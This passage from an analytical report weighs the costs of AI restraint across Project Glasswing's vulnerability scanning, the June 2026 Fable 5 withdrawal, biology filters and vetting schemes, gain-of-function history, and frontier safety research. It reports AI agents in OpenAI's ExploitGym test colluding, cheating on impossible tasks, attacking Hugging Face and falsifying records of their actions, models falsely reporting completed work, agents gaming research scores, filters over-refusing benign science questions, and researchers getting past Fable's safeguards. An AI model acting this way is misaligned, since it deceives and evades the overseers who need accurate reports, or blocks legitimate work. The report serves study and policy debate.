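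Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on a publicly available model at the time, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had engineers on hand and didn't have to go through volunteers.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed the project since it began and is much harsher about it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which marked 217 as fixed in November, only 15 more than in September. Over the same two months, the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. Garrity noticed in September that the two counts didn't match, and it is hard to say whether repairs have stalled without knowing why they differ. By either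 count, repairs are far behind discoveries.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) also questions how serious the flaws are, comparing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for valid findings is compatible with this, since it covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and counts as valid any bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers won't fix.

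While a flaw waits to be reviewed and reported, an attacker could find it, just as another researcher could. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This gets reports out sooner, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) notes that it moves the work of checking onto the maintainers.

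Lack of access to a model that finds flaws was not the main constraint on volunteer projects. More access would have helped them if they had also used the model to write patches, as many Glasswing partners do. Organisations with their own code and engineers would have lost more without access.

### Who had to wait

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme's roughly 200 members are a tiny fraction of that, but the number understates its reach because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

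European banks were among those without access to Mythos. Before a meeting of euro-area finance ministers in early May, Spain's economy minister Carlos Cuerpo said that Europe had to "ensure our companies have access to these models", according to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026). Access depended on Washington as well as Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that Washington had so far refused.

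The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks* describes large American banks with access to Mythos rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged. Euro-area banks had no access, but Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) told them this was "not an excuse for inaction". They were still waiting for access on 7 July, when the ECB gave them until 31 October to submit plans for their defence. Canepa's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* summarises the ECB's advice, which was to protect systems that face the internet, replace ageing technology and repair flaws faster. Banks can do all of that without Mythos, though perhaps not as well.

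The restrictions also failed to keep out some unauthorized users. A group of hobbyists on the chat service Discord used Mythos without permission, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model*, while Europe's banks could not use it. The article does not mention any damage by the group.

Small organisations may gain little even if they get access. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it was a "huge, open question" how much the project would help organisations with fewer resources. She also asked whether AI companies should be the ones to decide whom to invite.

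Rivals soon offered alternatives. OpenAI had already put GPT-5.5 on sale in April. Payment Expert (2026) reports that after Anthropic restricted its model, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the European Commission and member states offering help. In May, OpenAI unveiled Daybreak and Microsoft unveiled MDASH, both systems for finding vulnerabilities.

By October Anthropic had moved from a list of invited partners to an application process. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access, each of which includes Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocked requests.

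### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

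The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable had also written code to demonstrate one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If so, the order denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

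Anthropic was testing its own product to defend itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said they involved requests for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The government's side is harder to assess because it had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared.

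Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, opposed the order in an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed and that he organised. In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he told Axios that it was "absolutely foolish" to shut down America's best tools while China was stockpiling flaws. The critics also feared that, in the longer term, punishing a developer because its model can find flaws might lead other developers to remove that ability, which defenders already rely on.

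On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The public got Fable back on 1 July. Some early Glasswing members, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, had kept the older Mythos Preview after the order. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had been about to join the programme, lost its place, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

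Nobody seems to have measured how much the withdrawal harmed defenders. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, says the withdrawal cut into the already shrinking time for building up defences. The article gives no count of delayed repairs or successful attacks. Measuring the effect would require comparing repairs at organisations that kept a Mythos model with repairs at similar organisations that lost one.

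The withdrawal probably did little direct harm to defenders. It lasted 19 days, the public had used Fable for only three days before it began, and older models still worked. Anthropic already had thousands of candidate flaws in open-source software waiting for human review, so a short break in finding more would hardly have delayed any patches. Companies that used Mythos 5 to repair their own code could have been hurt more.

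Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging, a cost that remained after the order ended.

Anthropic objected that the process behind this order was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts. It did not argue that governments should never block a model. In June, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to stop the release of dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

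### Wide release or a head start?

On the day Fable came back, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that such restrictions make people much less safe. He thinks who adopts a model, and how fast, matters more than what the model can do. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software, so they can check it before release.

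Saxe thinks defenders also have more to gain than attackers. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation they want by traditional means, so AI adds little to what they can achieve. Other attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which are a few months behind closed ones. They are unlikely to rely on a closed model whose developer watches for abuse and blocks them. Saxe therefore wants developers to release closed models widely, while monitoring for misuse and responding to it quickly.

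He extends the argument to open-weight models, with a different justification. He admits that stronger American open-weight models would help some attackers. But he thinks there is a greater danger if American companies leave that market to China, because software under Chinese influence could then run commands on servers throughout the democracies.

Defenders do control the software, and Mozilla's 271 repairs show how much that can help them. But even if AI adds little for skilled attackers, it might let unskilled ones attempt things they couldn't do before. And many of the weaknesses Saxe most wants to fix, such as exposed administration pages, outdated software and missing login checks, can be found without a frontier model, so withholding the best model does little to stop anyone from fixing them.

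People who favor giving defenders a head start accept that the capability will spread. Berkman Klein Center's *Anthropic Fable saga proves we have opened AI Pandora's box* (2026) quotes Schneier, who expects other leading developers to be a few months behind Anthropic and open models less than a year behind, so that a ban can "only" delay the problem "for a short while". Even a short delay may be enough for defenders to benefit from going first. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous period is when models find flaws quickly and people repair them slowly. Attackers will do less damage in that period if the owners of the most important software can do much of their repair work before attackers have the same tool.

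### What four months can buy

Suppose that defenders with access halve their unrepaired flaws every two months, and that attackers get an equally good tool after four months. By then, defenders with access have repaired three quarters of their flaws, while defenders without it have repaired none.

In general, if the number of open flaws halves every *h* months, the share left after *t* months is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). The result is quite sensitive to both numbers:

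| Time to halve open flaws | Left after a 2-month head start | Left after 4 months | Left after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 2 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 89% | 79% | 63% |

A company with engineers to spare might be near the top of this table, while volunteer projects seem closer to the bottom. If Anthropic had sent all its open-source reports on 7 April, the 12% that maintainers had patched by November would imply a halving time of about three years. It sent many of them much later, so the real pace is faster, but a few months' head start would still let such projects patch only a small share of their vulnerabilities.

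The share of flaws covered by early access matters as much as how quickly owners repair them. If early access reaches the owners of only a tenth of the flaws, 92.5% of all flaws are still open after four months, even though those owners have repaired three-quarters of theirs.

That doesn't yet show that wide release would be better, because wide release may hand the tool to attackers on the first day. To compare the two, we can count how long the average flaw stays open while attackers have the tool. When flaws halve every two months, the average one takes 2.9 months to repair. Suppose that the defenders who must wait get the tool after four months, while the date on which attackers get an equivalent from somewhere else varies:

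| Attackers get an equivalent tool | Exposure with early access | Exposure for those who wait |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | 0.7 months | 2.9 months |
| After 2 months | 1.4 months | 4.9 months |
| At once | 2.9 months | 6.9 months |

If everyone, including attackers, gets the tool on the first day, every defender is exposed for 2.9 months. So when attackers would otherwise wait four months, a head start helps the defenders who get it and leaves the others no worse off than wide release would. When attackers need only two months, the defenders without a head start are much worse off, and the head start reduces average exposure only if it covers more than about 58% of the flaws. When attackers already have an equivalent tool, the head start offers no advantage.

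Saxe would dispute that wide release arms attackers at once. If monitoring keeps attackers off the released model, every defender gets the exposure in the middle column, and wide release is better in the first two rows as well. The disagreement is therefore about how well a developer can keep attackers off a public model and whether excluded defenders get access before attackers find a substitute.

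Anthropic's actual schedule was better for excluded defenders than the one in the example. The public first got Fable about two months after the launch of Project Glasswing, while open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. But Fable's filters blocked a good deal of defensive work, so the excluded defenders didn't really get the same tool. In the meantime, they could search their code with weaker public models.

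### Who has gained so far?

Attackers don't seem to have exploited many of the flaws that AI has helped find. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 published vulnerabilities found with AI and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities. By November, Garrity had linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found attacks on two.

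Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the count includes only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it, so it may never be counted. A successful repair programme would also produce a low rate of attacks, so the figures fit Anthropic's account as well as Garrity's.

Attackers are getting faster, whatever the cause. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* reports, from the same VulnCheck data, that for half of exploited flaws the first confirmed attack now comes within 80 days of publication, down from 120 days a year earlier. In about 23% of cases, the attack came on or before the day of publication, leaving defenders no time to respond. This trend began before Mythos. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, confirmed attacks on 146 newly published serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

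HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has identified the first AI-developed attack by real attackers on a previously unknown flaw. But Saxe, who has read the major AI companies' misuse reports, thinks AI has mostly improved tactics attackers already had, especially reconnaissance and tricking people.

The clearest change for defenders is the number of vulnerabilities being fixed. Microsoft's July security update covered 622, three times the previous record of 206, set in June. Customers still have to install the patches. CyberScoop warns that it is too soon to draw conclusions from the first half of the year, because Glasswing, Daybreak and MDASH all began partway through it. Fable 5, the first model of its class available to the public, was out for only a few days of that period.

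## Does restraint slow defences against biological threats?

Engineers can sometimes repair a software flaw within days, but the Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took about eleven months. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British and American regulators first authorised a vaccine that December. Outbreak detection networks and stockpiles of masks and drugs also take months or years to build. The four-month head start that let software defenders repair three quarters of their flaws in the earlier example would be too short to develop a new vaccine. Defenders also can't tailor a vaccine in advance to a pathogen nobody has seen.

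A disease released in a single attack could also spread from person to person. If infections double every week, each week of delay in the response doubles the number of people infected. A four-month delay multiplies that number by more than 100,000, unless the spread slows because fewer people are left to infect. Such rapid growth makes both misuse of an AI model and any delay to a vaccine more dangerous. The effect of restraint therefore depends heavily on how much the restricted models would speed up defences.

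AI models speed up some stages of drug development far more than others. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. But *Claude accelerates protein design*, which Anthropic published that August, acknowledges that many other parts of drug development depend more on policy and operations than on science. If a vaccine took ten months to develop, including one month of design, designing it ten times as fast would save about 27 days, or 9% of the total.

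Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the remaining time. Withholding AI design tools would have delayed that vaccine very little. Withholding them could do more harm between outbreaks, when researchers look for drugs that work against whole families of viruses and discovery is a larger share of the work.

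### Blocking biological questions

Until June 2026, Claude's filters blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model instead. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks.

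Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes two dangers that help explain the change: people with basic technical training could make known kinds of weapon, and expert-backed teams could make something far worse than Covid-19. A filter can look for a beginner's questions about a known weapon, but an expert planning an attack often asks questions that resemble those of legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

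The filters caught a lot of harmless work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the older model answered about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers quickly objected to the rerouting. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist complained that the filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

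In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the older model by about 85% in its tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. If people's questions stayed the same, the two changes together would leave about 9% of the original number of blocks.

Most of this improvement benefited patients, students and doctors. In August Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That remained largely true in November. So the falling number of blocks is a poor measure of how much the restrictions hinder the scientists who might develop defences.

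Scientists whose requests are blocked lose less because the model that answers instead is itself quite capable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step towards many drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A scientist with unrestricted access to Opus 5.5 would therefore lose little on this task. But Fable sends biology requests to the older Opus 5, which has safeguards of its own, so the scientists it turns away probably lose more.

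In June, Anthropic's alternative to the filtered release was to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. Biologists were no worse off than they would have been during that wait, and everyone else got the model sooner. Compared with an unfiltered release, biologists lost the use of the best model for their work.

Whether that loss was worthwhile depends on how much Fable would have helped an attacker. Anthropic found in its own assessments that Fable could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. The anonymous biologist thinks Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk without showing much competence in biology, and fears that such claims will lead to harsh regulation of ordinary biotechnology. Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement because Anthropic has reason not to publish the details of its most worrying tests.

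### Exempting vetted scientists

Trusted access is meant to reduce these costs, in biology as in cybersecurity. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers to such a scheme within weeks. It did not announce the first participants until September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company had set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then. Applications were open by November.

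So even the first participants waited about three months. In Anthropic's tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets were usable binders, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. If a waiting laboratory relied on typical methods, and would have matched Anthropic's results with the model, it would have needed three to five times as many candidates to get the same number of usable binders.

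OpenAI runs similar schemes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. OpenAI says its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations OpenAI's mainline models, but those that need GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, must apply separately.

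These rules suit large companies and universities, which already have contracts and compliance staff. A small laboratory in a country where a new disease first appears may have neither. Some public bodies may help close that gap. NTI's *Risky Business* mentions that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, is developing its own programme for trusted users. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent misuse. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the lab's government funding at £100 million, and commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic at up to £200 million more.

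*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for relying much more on vetting. Its title refers to banks' "know your customer" checks. The paper argues that filters that judge requests by content are poorly suited to biology, partly because people can get around them.

Anthropic's experience that year supports the criticism of filters. In September it described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic couldn't tell what the researchers intended. It closed the accounts because the work was sensitive and the users had hidden where they were or what they were doing.

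Vetting would have shown Anthropic who these people were, but not what they meant to do with the results. A respectable employer doesn't guarantee good intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Vetting reduces the burden of restraint on honest researchers, but it still needs to be combined with monitoring.

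### Leaving knowledge out of training

A developer can also remove hazardous material from a model's training text, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dual-use biology. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, while their general abilities were unaffected.

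The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of further training on the subject. This restraint is therefore one of the few that might survive publication of the weights, though a group with enough data and computing power could presumably still overcome it.

"General abilities" covers subjects such as mathematics and common knowledge, but not the virology that the filter removed, which a vaccine researcher may need. Removing it therefore hinders much the same people as blocking questions does. Exempting anyone is also harder. A company can unblock questions for a vetted scientist within minutes, but to add the missing knowledge, it has to train the model further or keep a second version.

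*Deep Ignorance* found that the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. This partly solves the problem for an honest virologist, who can give the model the relevant papers. It is also the main weakness of filtering as a safeguard, because an attacker who has those papers can do the same. The models were also small by current standards, and larger ones might work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining training data.

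The AI model Evo 2 shows that leaving out selected training data can preserve useful abilities. The Arc Institute and its partners trained it on genomes instead of ordinary text, and left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Hindustan Times reports that scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute still used Evo models to design 16 working viruses that kill the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses of this kind might one day treat infections. But James Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that further training could restore some of what Evo 2 lacked, so the omission gave weaker protection than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

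### Publishing in tiers

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of something dangerous. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical material. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study led by Microsoft, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the screening software could recognise harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned, and report that thousands of the redesigned versions got through.

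The team kept the problem confidential while it worked with screening companies to fix it. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. *Science* published the study in October 2025, about two years after the project began, but left out the most sensitive data and code. Researchers who want those must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that checks who they are and why they need the material. The checks are stricter for more sensitive material.

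In this case restraint helped defenders, because the people who could repair the software knew about the gap before anyone else did. But it disadvantaged outside researchers, who learned of the problem late and now need permission to check the results in full. The repair also does nothing about suppliers that don't screen their orders. Still, the arrangement avoided the choice governments and journals faced over bird flu research in 2011, between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

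### The dispute over gain-of-function research

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Natural H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

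That December, an advisory board to the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, but it lasted about a year. The board wanted health officials and other scientists with a good reason to see the full results, but nobody could set up a workable system for sharing them. In March 2012, the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full.

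Supporters said the experiments showed which changes in wild viruses to watch for and which strains to prepare vaccines against. Scientists in the World Health Organization's flu network later said they had used such findings for both purposes. Critics, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, replied that surveillance of animals was too patchy and slow for a list of mutations to be much use, and that a mutation's effect can differ from one strain to another. They also pointed out that safer methods could answer many of the same questions.

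The two sides disagreed even more about the danger. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of this work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start one less than once in 33 billion years, a risk millions of times lower. With estimates so far apart, even a fairly precise figure for the benefits wouldn't have settled the argument.

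In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories with anthrax and bird flu, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially applied to 21 projects. Some were trying to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test vaccines and drugs on them. The coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric protested that stopping would delay treatments for a disease that was already killing people. The rules allowed exemptions for urgent public health work. The National Institutes of Health let several projects restart before the end of the year, and eventually exempted 10 of the 21.

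The other 11 waited until December 2017, when the government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews. Nobody has identified an outbreak that was worse because of that delay, although a discovery it prevented would be very hard to detect. The coronavirus research that later mattered most for the Covid-19 vaccines doesn't suggest a large loss, because American scientists did it during the pause without needing to make any virus more dangerous. They worked out how to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system.

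The critics exaggerated when they claimed that the field had delivered nothing. Baric's group used a mouse-adapted SARS virus to test remdesivir, which doctors later gave to Covid-19 patients. But this benefit came from adapting viruses to mice, the kind of work that was exempted from the pause. It does little to justify the ferret experiments, which mainly produced information for surveillance and vaccine planning. The pause seems to have done fairly little harm because it covered only three kinds of virus and let some of the most useful projects resume early.

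The order President Trump signed on 5 May 2025 is much broader. It applies to dangerous gain-of-function research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have significant consequences for society. It ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries of concern, and suspended that funding in the United States until a new policy was ready. By July the NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might be covered. They included studies of tuberculosis, which kills over a million people a year but seems much less likely than flu to cause a sudden laboratory-made pandemic.

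The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, and they missed the deadline. More than a year later, Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) still counted federal rules for risky research among the gaps that Anthropic's five cases had exposed. Scientists whose work stopped under the order had lost time, and the government still had not clearly told them which experiments were too dangerous to do.

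## Does safety research need the dangerous capabilities?

The flu researchers of 2011 made viruses more dangerous in order to learn how to defend against them. Some AI companies justify training ever stronger models in a similar way, arguing that nobody can learn to make powerful AI safe by studying weak AI. If they are right, a developer who holds back also slows the research that would make it safe to continue, and a one-year pause gains much less than a year of progress on safety. Most of this research is on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend.

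### How the argument has changed since 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Researchers also have to see how problems and remedies change as models grow. Finally, if large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on them could provide convincing evidence.

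Anthropic acknowledged that small models could have been enough in principle, and that its research on frontier models might hasten the arrival of dangerous ones. But too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they list this claim among the arguments for it. If knowledge of alignment advances only as fast as the models do, slowing the models also slows the growth of that knowledge, and a pause might achieve very little.

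In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive used the same claim to argue for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out any serious deception, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment.

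His conclusion about 2023 is convenient for Anthropic, which had just begun offering Claude to the public. But his reasoning can be judged separately from his motives, and it implies that the value of a pause depends on when it comes.

### Early or late?

Suppose safety researchers learn one unit a year from weak models and three from strong ones. A one-year pause adds one unit if it happens while models are weak, and three if it happens once they are strong. The earlier pause delays the strong models but doesn't change how long researchers have with them before the dangerous ones arrive.

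Waiting for the better moment may mean missing it, though. Competition could be fiercer by then, or progress so fast that nobody recognises the moment in time. With these numbers, waiting is the better plan only if the later pause has more than a one in three chance of still happening. Amodei's own account suggests that this chance can shrink quickly. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

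A pause at both times is possible, unless the first uses up the political support for the second. The threshold of one in three comes entirely from the assumption that researchers learn three times as much from strong models as from weak ones. If they learned just as much from weak models, there would be no reason to wait. How much more researchers learn from strong models depends on what they are trying to find out.

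### Failures that appear only in strong models

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

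METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside study of what happened. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

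Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They formed large joint projects, in which one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. The attack grew out of these projects, and its main purpose seems to have been finding out how the test's scoring worked.

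Researchers could hardly have discovered this by studying the chatbots of 2023, because it took agents that could work for days and divide up a complicated job. But the cheating also occurs in models that were already on the market. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. So an older model would have been enough to study why agents cheat, though perhaps not to study how hundreds of them cooperate.

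OpenAI also had a chance to see the problem sooner. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it noticed only after the attack. A newer model would not have helped OpenAI notice sooner, because people needed to look more closely at the models they already had.

Researchers still have plenty to learn from the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposals for tracing such behaviour to its origins in training. One is to remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. That takes time and access to the developer's data, and a pause in training stronger models would allow more time.

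### Tests that cause the harm they look for

Testing for dangerous abilities requires the newest model, because nobody can measure what a model can do without access to it. This justifies testing a model once it exists, but doesn't show that anyone should build it. If OpenAI had never trained GPT-6.1 Astra, it would not have needed to find out how deceptive the model was. An organization can also test a rival's system without building its own, as the American and British institutes that tested Kimi K3 showed.

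The best argument for building a model in order to test it is Anthropic's fourth reason, that governments and rivals may not believe in a danger until someone demonstrates it. The Hugging Face attack had some of this effect, as Amodei names it as one of the two things that convinced him that development must slow down.

It was also an attack on a real company, and it happened because OpenAI was testing for the ability to carry out such attacks. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

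The evidence from such tests is also getting harder to trust. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the account of their actions. A developer that relies on those records to judge a model's safety could reach the wrong conclusion.

Better isolation and checking beforehand that the tasks are possible would both reduce the danger, but they take time, and a company hurrying towards a release has little of it. Researchers can also learn from past incidents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates them on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and how much it did to hide its actions. Studying past incidents adds no new danger, but it can only reveal abilities that some agent has already used.

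### AI systems as alignment researchers

METR's investigators had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Safety research in general is also short of people. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025. Carlsmith wants AI to do much of the alignment research, and a core reason is that he considers human researchers too scarce and too slow.

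Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an early attempt to automate alignment research, from April 2026. The task was to find how a weak AI model can teach a stronger one without holding it back, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0% means the stronger model does no better than its teacher, and 100% means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

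The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the method brought no significant gain when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than those in the experiment. It also worked less well on code, and some agents had tried to game the score. This supports Anthropic's 2023 claim that researchers have to check how methods change with scale. But Sonnet 4 was almost a year old by then, so the check needed a large commercial model, but not the latest one.

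In August, a bigger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested agents on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and power-seeking. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities was disqualified.

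For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. The methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* gives the range of results, along with figures for a further experiment on a much larger model:

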